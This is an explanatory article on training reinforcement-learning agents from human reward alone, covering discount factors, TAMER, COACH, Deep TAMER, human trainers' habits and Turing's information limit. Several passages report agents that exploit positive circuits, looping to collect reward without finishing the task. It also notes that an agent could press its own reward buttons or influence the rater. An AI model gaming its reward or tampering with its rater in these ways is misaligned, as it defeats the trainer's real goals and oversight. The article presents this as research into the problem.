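# Training a general-purpose agent with human reward alone: how it works, what it costs and how it fails

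## Training an agent with rewards from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numbers that score what it does. The agent might control a robot, play a game or write text. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule before training starts. In training from human reward, a person instead watches the agent and gives positive or negative rewards in response to its behaviour. This person is called the rater, and a rater who teaches one agent live is its trainer. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists tasks to which researchers had already applied the method, including Tetris, balancing a pole, simulated cooking, a text-based online social world and several jobs for physical robots.

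The usual motive is practical. Knox, whose doctoral thesis *Learning from human-generated reward* calls the method "interactive shaping", points out that most people who live with robots will not know how to program them, though anyone can approve or disapprove. However, all the tasks listed above are narrow. Whether human reward alone could produce an agent that does many different kinds of work is a much harder question.

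### The training loop

For example, the owner of a household robot might teach it with a remote that has a green button for a reward of +1 and a red button for −1. The robot is at its dock, and the owner wants it to take the dirty cups from the living-room table to the kitchen sink.

The robot first reads the state from its sensors, which is where it is, where the cups are and whether its gripper is holding anything. It then picks an action, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The owner watches and either presses a button, which sends the robot a number, or presses nothing, which counts as zero in this example. The robot receives the number along with a new state and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Then the cycle starts again. One attempt at the task, from the dock to the last cup in the sink, is an episode.

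A very simple learner keeps a table of estimates of the reward that follows each action in each state. All the estimates start at zero, and after each button press the learner moves the relevant one halfway towards the reward it got. Two green presses for closing the gripper on a cup raise that estimate from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. A red press then lowers it to −0.125, so one mistaken press can undo two correct ones. The robot usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries one at random, because the owner can only reward actions it has taken. A real house has far too many states for a table, so designers today often use a neural network instead, which applies what the robot learns in one state to similar ones.

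Immediate reward is rarely all that matters. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal as the largest possible return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. Suppose the robot grasps a cup, carries it to the kitchen and puts it in the sink, and the owner presses green only at the end. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return at the moment of grasping is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so grasping is worth something. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, the return is 0, and the robot has no reason to pick up the cup at all. The designer sets γ, and the owner has probably never heard of it.

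The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. For example, if the robot, holding a cup in the hallway, can expect a return of 0.8 after turning towards the kitchen, but only 0.5 on average from its current behaviour there, then turning has an advantage of 0.3.

Two assumptions in this standard picture fit a human rater poorly. The first is that the next reward depends only on the current state and action (and chance), but the owner may press red because she remembers a cup that the robot broke last week. The second is that the agent cannot change how its reward is computed at will. Sutton and Barto place that computation outside the agent because the reward defines the task, but in a living room the remote lies on the same table as the cups, so the robot might be able to press the buttons itself.

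### What the single signal leaves out

It helps to separate human reward from the other ways of getting a task into a machine, since most working systems mix them.

A programmed reward is a formula written in advance that a computer evaluates at every step. For a robot that collects empty drinks cans, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. Such a rule takes very little computation to apply and stays the same throughout training. The owner with the remote instead relies on her own judgement, which she may be unable to put into words and which researchers expect to shift during a training session.

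In a demonstration, the owner does the task, perhaps by moving the robot's arm, and the agent copies her. This shows the agent the right action, whereas a reward only grades the action it tried. But the demonstrator has to be able to do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person who gives feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance. Knox and Stone also note that the reward interface stays the same from task to task and that the trainer sees what the agent has learned as she teaches. They speculate that giving rewards takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating.

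Instructions and corrections carry even more information. "Put the cups in the sink" gives the robot its goal before it moves, and "not the sofa, the sink" gives it the better action afterwards. A red press when the robot leaves a cup on the sofa only rules out the sofa, without indicating where the cup should go.

Training with human reward alone means doing without all of these, and without any score from a game or simulator. The trainer's feedback is then the only evaluation the agent gets, which is the condition Knox and Stone study. The agent still perceives the world, and a designer still chooses its sensors, learning algorithm and discount factor. The owner may talk to the robot, but it hears her words only as sounds, and it can connect "kitchen" with the kitchen only because green presses tend to follow when it goes there. Taken strictly, the condition also rules out a robot that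 starts with a language model, because that model has already learned a great deal from text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. For a single task, a programmer can often find a workable score, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in chess. It is hard to see what formula would work for a robot that should clear cups today, keep a toddler away from the stove tomorrow and next week do something nobody has thought of yet. The main attraction of human reward for a general agent is that the owner can use the same two buttons for all of these tasks without rewriting anything. The drawback is that the owner has to convey everything they want, on every task, through those two buttons.

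### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone divide the problem into two parts. First, the designer defines a learning objective, which is a quantity computed from the human reward. The agent then uses experience to improve that quantity. The trainer also has a task objective, which is the behaviour she wants. The agent never observes the task objective, but she will judge the result by it.

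In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards only the actions that bring it closer. Suppose the robot is five steps away, each step towards her earns +1, and the episode ends when it arrives. The learning objective is the plain sum of all future rewards (γ = 1). A robot that goes straight to her collects 5, and then the rewards stop. A robot that alternates steps forward and back, starting with a step forward, has collected 6 by its eleventh step and can continue for as long as she keeps rewarding it. The second robot does better by the learning objective, even though it never arrives. If only the discount factor changes, to γ = 0, the robot considers only the immediate reward. Each step towards her earns 1 and each step away earns nothing, so it walks straight to her.

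The same trainer rewards both robots in the same way, but the designer told each robot's algorithm to maximise a different quantity. A better algorithm would only make the first robot shuttle back and forth more reliably. Knox and Stone therefore insist on measuring both how well the agent maximises its learning objective and how well the resulting behaviour serves the task objective. They report many agents that do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A real trainer might notice the shuttling and stop pressing green, so which learning objective works best depends on how people actually give rewards, and finding that out requires experiments with human trainers.

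Programmed rewards have the same difficulty. Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They say the reward should convey what to achieve and let the agent work out how. A live trainer finds this advice hard to follow. If the owner rewards the robot only when a cup is in the sink, an untrained robot may never earn a reward. She therefore rewards the steps along the way, and the robot can then pursue each of those steps for its own sake.

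Every failure of training by human reward can be described as a gap between these two objectives. Sometimes the agent gets too few rewards, or rewards that are too confused, to make progress on either. In the more troubling cases, the learning objective keeps rising while the task objective stays flat or falls, because the work merely looks right to the rater or because the agent has found a way to influence the rater or the remote.

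### A plan to raise a general agent by reward

The experiments above concern single tasks. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), then at Facebook's AI research group, proposed the far more ambitious project of training a general agent from scratch with a teacher's messages and rewards. They acknowledged drawing heavily on Turing's 1950 idea of a "child machine".

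Mikolov and colleagues' agent, the Learner, starts as a blank slate that receives one stream of bits and sends another. A Teacher sends it messages and rewards of +1 or −1. The Environment works like an old text adventure game, with walls, water, apples and pears, and responds to simple typed commands. The reward has only two values so that human users don't have to worry about how much to give; someone who wants to give more can reward the Learner several times. The Learner maximises its average reward over time, so it favours the quicker of two ways to finish a task.

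The Teacher trains the Learner in stages. It first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words. Next it asks for a command such as "I move". The Learner produces gibberish and gets no reward until one of its strings happens to contain the command. Later it finds the shortest string that works. In the next stage the command must also have its effect, so a Learner that walks into a barrier gets nothing. The Teacher then gives orders like "find an apple", which require the Learner to move and look repeatedly until an apple turns up, and sets exercises that reward it for asking the Teacher for directions. Rewards become rarer as the orders become more abstract. They might stop altogether in the Learner's "adulthood" if by then it has acquired habits, such as curiosity, that keep it learning.

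At the end of this training, the agent would be a household assistant. In one example, a man tells it that his elderly mother's doctor wants her to move for an hour a day. The next day the assistant finds her a 15-minute yoga video, and when she mentions that she is going shopping, it suggests a market far enough away to make up the remaining 45 minutes. A general-purpose agent has to handle tasks like this one, for which no programmer would have written a score. The user could still reward or punish the assistant, but Mikolov and colleagues expected this to be rare, since by then the machine would treat "No, don't do this again" much as it treats a reward of −1.

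The roadmap relies only partly on human reward. In the early stages the Teacher is a script that rewards only exact matches to a short list of acceptable answers, and human users take over later. The Teacher's messages also come to include directions that no reward could convey. The roadmap provides no evidence that such an education would succeed. It offers no concrete design for the Learner and describes the learning methods of the time as far from adequate. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), called it the only end-to-end proposal for training such an agent, but found that it lacked substance on the most difficult points, such as long-term memory and combining old skills into new ones. A group that included all three of its authors followed it with *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), a platform for testing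 machines against a list of requirements for general AI.

### How developers train general models today

Developers did build general-purpose systems, but in nearly the reverse order of the roadmap. Mikolov and colleagues put reward first and left reading large amounts of text until the Learner had mastered the basics. Developers of large language models start with the text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, they train a model to predict the next word from the words before it, without any human ratings. *RLP* (2025) describes next-word prediction as the standard pre-training objective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

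Reward is added afterwards, during post-training, and people supply only part of it. Developers fine-tune the model on selected datasets and apply at least two kinds of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, and a program called a reward model, which has learned to predict their choices, supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, fixed rules compare the model's output with a reference answer, which suits mathematics and programming (*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, 2025). AI systems also act as raters. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu and Yang (2025) survey training data that include human annotations, preference data made with the help of AI, and problems whose answers a program can check.

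Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model from the summer of 2026, was trained with the same mixture. The *Claude Opus 5 system card* describes pre-training on public, private and machine-generated data, then post-training towards the values in a document the company calls a constitution, with crowd workers helping by choosing between outputs. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists the preference data for reinforcement learning as one item in a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

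Training with human reward alone is thus a limiting case, reached by removing prediction, fine-tuning data, AI raters and automatic checks. Language models are still the richest source of evidence on what happens when an agent pursues human approval at scale. But a language model can already write fluently before it receives its first reward, so this evidence gives little indication of how many rewards a person would have to give to teach an agent to write fluently from scratch.

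## What a trainer's reward is taken to mean

When the owner presses green, the robot receives the number 1, and the designer has to decide what that number means. Researchers have built learning algorithms on three interpretations. The first treats the number as an amount of something valuable, which the agent should collect as much of as possible over time. The second treats it as a judgment of what the agent has just done, and the third as a sign that the agent has just done better than usual.

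### Reward as a quantity to add up

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity to add up. This works well enough when a programmer has written the reward, but human trainers tend to reward more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still bad at the task. Knox and Stone later totalled the rewards that 46 people had given to agents learning either Tetris or a simple driving task. Forty-five had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more reward than punishment.

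Nobody has settled why, but Thomaz and her co-authors suggest that people want to encourage the learner, or that they give up on punishment because the robot doesn't visibly react to it.

Whatever the cause, this generosity is dangerous for an agent that values the future. The robot that shuttled back and forth in front of its trainer did so at γ = 1, but the same thing can happen at lower discount factors. Suppose the household robot is holding a cup, one step from the sink. Finishing pays +1 and ends the episode. If the robot steps back instead, the owner punishes it only about half the time, so a step back costs 0.5 on average. Returning pays +1, because the robot is again approaching the sink. If it goes back and forth forever, its return is

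−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

With a discount factor γ of 0.7, never finishing is worth 0.39, which is less than the 1 for finishing, so the robot puts the cup in the sink. At γ = 0.9, never finishing is worth 2.11, so the robot never finishes. The two options are equally good at a γ of about 0.82.

The owner could press green several times at the sink to make finishing more attractive. At γ = 0.9, three presses would be enough. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 24.6, so she would need 25. At γ = 1, the value of circling has no limit, so no number of presses would be enough. She could also punish every step back, but then she would have to notice every loop of this kind, anywhere in the house, and make sure that none earns more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone call a repeatable loop with net positive reward a positive circuit, and they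 suspect that avoiding all such loops would be very unnatural for a trainer.

Designers seem to have worked around the problem without identifying it. Knox and Stone looked up the discount factors used in earlier projects, in some cases by writing to the researchers, and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas values below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

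Knox and Stone tested the idea in two ways. They first took records of 19 people who had trained an agent on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to get over the top. They fitted a model of each person's rewards and trained new agents on these models at different discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible result at γ = 1, a car that never reached the top in the 400 steps allowed, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Under every model, agents also received more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at collecting reward even though they failed the task. This evidence is limited because the 19 people had originally trained an agent that maximized only the next reward, and they might have given different rewards to one that took later rewards into account.

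In the other experiment, 42 people recruited online gave live training to a simulated robot that had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person got a robot with one of five discount factors and trained it until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), as was the smaller difference between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Each group had only seven to ten people. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit, so those robots would have circled forever if they had maximised the undiscounted sum of rewards.

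Within each group, every trainer whose robot never found the water had given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any trainer whose robot found it. Some trainers noticed the problem with reward themselves. One, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only the punishment key worked.

### Letting the task continue

If people reward too much, subtracting enough from every reward to make them all negative helps only if every way of ending the episode is good. A robot that loses reward with each step does best by ending the episode as soon as possible, even by falling down the stairs if they are closer than the sink. Knox and Stone reject this remedy because it takes away the trainer's power to decide which endings are desirable.

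Their own fix is to hide the ending from the agent. When the robot reaches the goal, it finds itself back at the start and its rewards continue. In the example, suppose that the start is two steps from the sink, that the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it, and that after delivering one cup the robot is back at the start with another. A robot that keeps delivering cups receives +1 at every step, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Circling next to the sink is still worth 2.11, so delivering cups is now better. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but it can in a task that ends, because the agent can collect the extra amount more often by staying longer.

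The repair worked in the maze. With 107 new trainers, robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 all did about equally well, and the 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. According to Knox and Stone, no one had previously used live human reward to successfully train an agent that gave substantial weight to the distant future.

If only the next reward counts, the trainer can teach a route but cannot convey what the route is for. To test this, Knox and Stone took robots that had learned the maze and blocked the best path just before the goal. Nine of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at 0.7 or 0. They also placed the robots on ten squares away from the usual route, and 18 of the 19 in the 0.99 group reached the goal from all ten. This second result is harder to interpret because the groups may have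 differed in how much of the maze they had explored. Still, an agent that has learned the goal could in principle find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind, which would be very valuable for a general agent.

The repair depends on the maze being tiny. The robot had a complete map and could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between steps. In a larger world, an agent has to concentrate on the situations it can soon reach. When Knox and Stone restricted the robot in this way, the median robot took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 without the restriction. They suspect that the trainers' generosity is again the cause. All estimates start at zero and most rewards are positive, so the squares the robot has visited get higher estimates than those it hasn't, and it stays near its starting point. The trainer can't correct this by rewarding the squares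 near the goal while the robot stays away from them.

They also added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the version with endings, the restricted planner did better than the thorough one, probably because it planned too poorly to find the positive circuits. Here too, better planning made the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Knox and Stone advised that practical applications use agents that consider only immediate reward, and that far-sighted agents be left to research.

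### Reward as a verdict on the last action

An agent with a discount factor of 0 need not be short-sighted, because the trainer already takes the future into account when she gives a reward. When the robot turns towards the kitchen with a cup, the owner presses green immediately because she knows where the kitchen is and what will happen next. An agent that also adds up future presses counts the future twice.

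Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an algorithm on this argument and named it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It treats each reward as a label on recent behaviour and learns to predict the label. At every time step the agent goes through the same routine:

1. It reads h, the sum of the rewards that the trainer has given since the last step.
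2. If h is not zero, it calculates the error, which is h minus the reward that its model predicted for the last action.
3. It adjusts the model to make the error smaller.
4. It observes the new state.
5. It predicts the reward for each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction.
6. It stores a description of that state and action for the next correction, takes the action and waits for the next step.

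If the trainer's reward, h, is zero, the agent skips the correction, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. In fast tasks, where several actions pass before a person can react, the agent divides the credit for each reward among the most recent actions.

The household robot's table of estimates was a crude version of the same idea, but it could not apply one press to many situations. In Tetris, TAMER describes each placement of a piece by how it changes the board, and predicts the trainer's reward as a weighted sum of these changes. Suppose one of the changes is the number of gaps that the piece covers, and all the weights start at zero. The agent covers two gaps and the trainer punishes it, so h = −1, the prediction was 0 and the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on covered gaps changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent then predicts 0.2 less reward for every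 gap it covers, anywhere on the board and with any piece, so one press affects its predictions in thousands of positions.

TAMER does not need to try random actions either, at least in the tasks Knox and Stone studied. If the agent keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, the punishments lower the reward it predicts for that action until some alternative has a higher prediction, and the agent switches. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

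Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, at least a quarter of them unable to program. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
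| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Human reward was by far the fastest way to train a decent player, but other methods eventually produced much better ones. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The pattern was similar but weaker in Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents. TAMER agents outperformed a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes, and then the conventional learner caught up.

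TAMER uses a simple weighted sum of features that a designer has to choose, such as gaps in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network that works from the screen image, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions a character, releases a ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The game's own score is hard to learn from, and several well-known algorithms reach only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

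A network that reads images has too many adjustable parameters for a person to train in one sitting. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network beforehand, using only images from random play and no rewards. This part learned to compress the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in total, into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. The trainer's rewards then only had to train the rest of the network. They also had the agent store every reward and train on the stored ones every ten time steps, whereas a new reward arrived only about every 25.

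Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 feedback signals. On average the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end six of the nine played better than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. The result supports the comparison with a sports coach, since people could recognise a good throw that they could not reliably make themselves. But Bowling has only four actions, and trainers can see within seconds how good a throw was. Knox and Stone had already listed tasks with hidden or delayed results as an open problem for TAMER, and much of what a household would want a general robot to do has such results.

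If a reward is a verdict, then strictly speaking it isn't a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense. Knox and Stone acknowledged in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that if a discount factor of 0 turned out to be ideal, the field might need another name for what trainers give.

### Reward as a comparison with usual behaviour

TAMER assumes that the trainer's presses reflect a function that gives each action in each state a fixed value, or at least one that changes slowly enough for the agent to follow. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) suspected instead that people judge an action against what the learner normally does, much as a parent praises a toddler for a drawing that would be disappointing if a teenager had made it.

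To test this, they asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on the green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. Participants learned beforehand which kind of dog they had, and rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was actually scripted. Each dog walked its usual route twice, and on the third attempt every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of this third walk, which was identical in all three groups.

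The step earned an average of +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People thus tended to praise the step if they had seen the dog do worse and to punish the same step in the same place if they hadn't, a pattern that no fixed function of state and action can produce.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of the action. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 0.5 and the good route 1. The alright route then has an advantage of 0.5 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, but −0.5 for a dog that usually takes the good one. This also explains why a trainer might stop praising a dog that has learned its lesson, because the good route has an advantage of 0 once the dog always takes it.

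The data fit this formula only loosely. A dog that has always taken the alright route and takes it again should get 0, but participants gave it −18.3, which was not significantly different from the rating for a dog whose behaviour had got worse. People seem to compare the dog partly with its past and partly with what they know it could do. So the experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

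The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Its agent doesn't predict rewards. It stores a policy, which gives a probability π(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and this policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ. After each piece of feedback f, the agent changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which moving θ makes the action just taken more probable, and α is a step size. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Because the agent takes probable actions more often, it would reinforce them too much without the division by π(s, a).

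Suppose the robot in the hallway can either turn towards the kitchen or wait, and a single number θ sets the probability of turning, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5. For this policy ∇p/p equals 1 − p, so with α = 1 a green press after a turn raises θ by 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A second press raises θ by another 0.38 and the probability to 0.71. Each press has less effect as turning becomes more likely. If the owner then stops pressing, the policy does not change.

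The update is a standard one from reinforcement learning, in which a second program, the critic, normally estimates the advantage. COACH uses the person's feedback instead. If that feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. The same result holds if the trainer compares an action's value with some other standard, as long as she applies that standard to every action in the same state. The demanding participants who gave −18.3 might therefore still be good trainers for a COACH agent. But the trainer must judge an action by its long-run consequences under the agent's current policy, which she can only guess by watching the agent.

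COACH avoids a failure of TAMER in which weak praise makes a robot abandon the action that was praised. Suppose a TAMER robot predicts a reward of 2.5 for staying next to a ball and 2 for moving forward. The prediction for staying is high because the trainer once pressed green many times in quick succession. The robot stays, and the trainer approves with a single press worth 1. The robot then moves its prediction for staying halfway towards 1, to 1.75. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the praise for staying causes the robot to leave. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this behaviour on a real robot. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, however weak the feedback is.

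The researchers used COACH to teach the same robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, although the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera images. One method came from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally gave a stronger reward that applied to a long stretch of its recent actions. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the only trainer had helped design COACH and the researchers had chosen by hand which image features the robot used.

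*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learned tasks in the game Minecraft from raw images, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to their probabilities, but a trainer who watches a jumble of different actions can't tell what to reward. The agent therefore always takes the most probable action, a deliberate departure from the theory that makes its behaviour easier to judge but loses the formal guarantee.

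### Reward as a message

All of these algorithms assume that a reward refers to something the agent has already done, but people do not always use it that way. In the study with Sophie, the simulated cook, participants could click on an object while giving a reward to show what the reward was about. The instructions described this as feedback. Of the 18 participants, 15 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf and Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved a reward. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people were telling her what to pick up next, and many participants confirmed this in interviews. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object that Sophie had last used.

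Sophie's algorithm could not treat a reward as a hint about what to do next. It ignored the object the teacher had clicked on and applied the reward to her latest step. If she had just put the eggs in the wrong place and her teacher rewarded the bowl to suggest using it next, the reward reinforced putting the eggs there. No discount factor fixes this, and neither does comparing the action with her usual behaviour. A separate button for hints would help, but then the agent would no longer be learning from reward alone.

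In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho and colleagues asked whether people who teach this way are reinforcing behaviour or communicating. MacGlashan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, cite it to support the claims that agents trying to maximise human feedback often fall into positive circuits, repeating a loop of actions that earns net positive feedback, and that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. Both claims make sense if feedback is a message. A teacher who says "yes, that way" at a turn doesn't mean that the pupil should go back and take it again, and she has no reason to repeat herself once the pupil knows the way.

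Feedback does not always taper off, however. Sophie's teachers rewarded her increasingly often over the first three quarters of training. According to Thomaz and colleagues, this was because Sophie's learning tended to show only when she started again after a failure, so people took a while to realise that their rewards were having an effect, and then gave more.

People also adapt to how the agent interprets them. Many of Sophie's teachers stopped clicking on objects when they noticed that it made no difference. In the maze experiment with endings, all trainers of robots that considered only the next reward gave more reward than punishment, while most trainers of robots with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. The choice of algorithm therefore changes the rewards people give, so button presses recorded with one algorithm can be misleading when used to train another.

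## How much information a reward carries

If people use rewards as messages, there should be a limit to how much they can say with them. Alan Turing described this limit in the paper that introduced the Turing test.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought that a machine could pass his test with about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to fill it. He therefore proposed to program something like a child's mind, with few built-in mechanisms and plenty of room to learn, and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments.

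Turing did not expect rewards alone to be enough. He wrote that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, then, roughly speaking, the amount of information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". His example is a child who would be very sore by the time he had learned the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow.

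The poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters including spaces. Suppose the child knows no English and considers the 26 letters and the space equally likely at every position. A yes/no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so the child needs at least 157 answers on average. To get close to that number, it has to ask questions that rule out about half the options, such as whether the next letter comes before N. If it can only guess one letter at a time, it needs 461 answers on average, and 429 of them are blows. If the teacher responds only to complete lines, the child has about 10⁴⁷ lines to try. Turing's limit is therefore a minimum, and a learner can easily need far more rewards.

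Turing also mentioned that he had taught such a machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, trace this remark to a design in a 1948 report. The machine existed only on paper. A table specified what it should do next in each state, but many of the entries were blank. When the machine came to a blank, it filled in 0 or 1 at random as a tentative entry. A pleasure signal made all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erased them. Turing trained one version, with an added memory tape, into a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right program. However, the trainer needed considerable intelligence, and Turing was a little disappointed that the process was not much like teaching a child.

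### Bits per reward

Information is easy to count in Turing's paper machine because each blank entry holds one binary digit, or bit. Suppose the machine has filled three blanks at random and the teacher gives pleasure only if all three are right, which has a probability of 1/8. A pleasure signal settles all three digits, so it carries 3 bits. A pain signal rules out only one of the eight combinations, so it carries 0.19 bits. Pain is seven times as likely as pleasure, so the machine learns an average of 0.54 bits per signal. If the teacher could tell it the three digits directly, it would learn all 3 bits at once.

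In general, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A yes/no reward that is positive with probability p therefore carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and the agent cannot learn more than this from it. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 a reward carries 0.47 bits, at p = 0.01 about 0.08 and at p = 0.001 about 0.01. The same holds at the other end of the scale: if the agent succeeds 99% of the time, each reward again carries only 0.08 bits.

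By this measure, the generosity of human trainers does little harm. Of the rewards Sophie's teachers gave, 69.8% were positive, and H(0.698) is 0.88 bits, only about an eighth less than the maximum. Rewards carry little information when a beginner almost never succeeds or an expert almost never fails. A trainer can avoid both cases by setting easy tasks at first and raising her standards as the agent improves. The virtual dog's trainers did something like this. Their shifting standards are a problem for TAMER, but they keep the rewards informative.

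### What the agent already knows

Suppose the household robot has to put away 20 kinds of object, and each kind belongs in one of 8 places. There are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible assignments. If the robot considers them all equally likely, the owner needs at least 60 yes/no rewards to convey the right one. More generally, if the agent initially gives probability q to the policy the teacher wants, the teacher has to supply about −log₂ q bits.

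If the robot already knows a lot about houses and gives a probability of 0.9 to the right place for each object, then q = 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and −log₂ q is about 3. Prior knowledge reduces the minimum from 60 rewards to about 3. It can also work against the owner. If she keeps her cups in a place that the robot gives a probability of only 0.001, her rewards must supply about 10 bits for the cups alone.

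Often more than one policy would satisfy the teacher, as Turing pointed out when he recommended that learning machines search partly at random. In that case q is the total probability of all those policies. If the owner doesn't care where 10 of the 20 kinds of object go, the untrained robot needs only 30 bits.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described a project from his early years at OpenAI in which q was tiny. The aim was to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent with no prior training hits keys and clicks at random, and it reaches a reward so rarely that it never learns. Karpathy thinks the project came far too early. Developers now train agents for the same kind of work, but they start from a language model.

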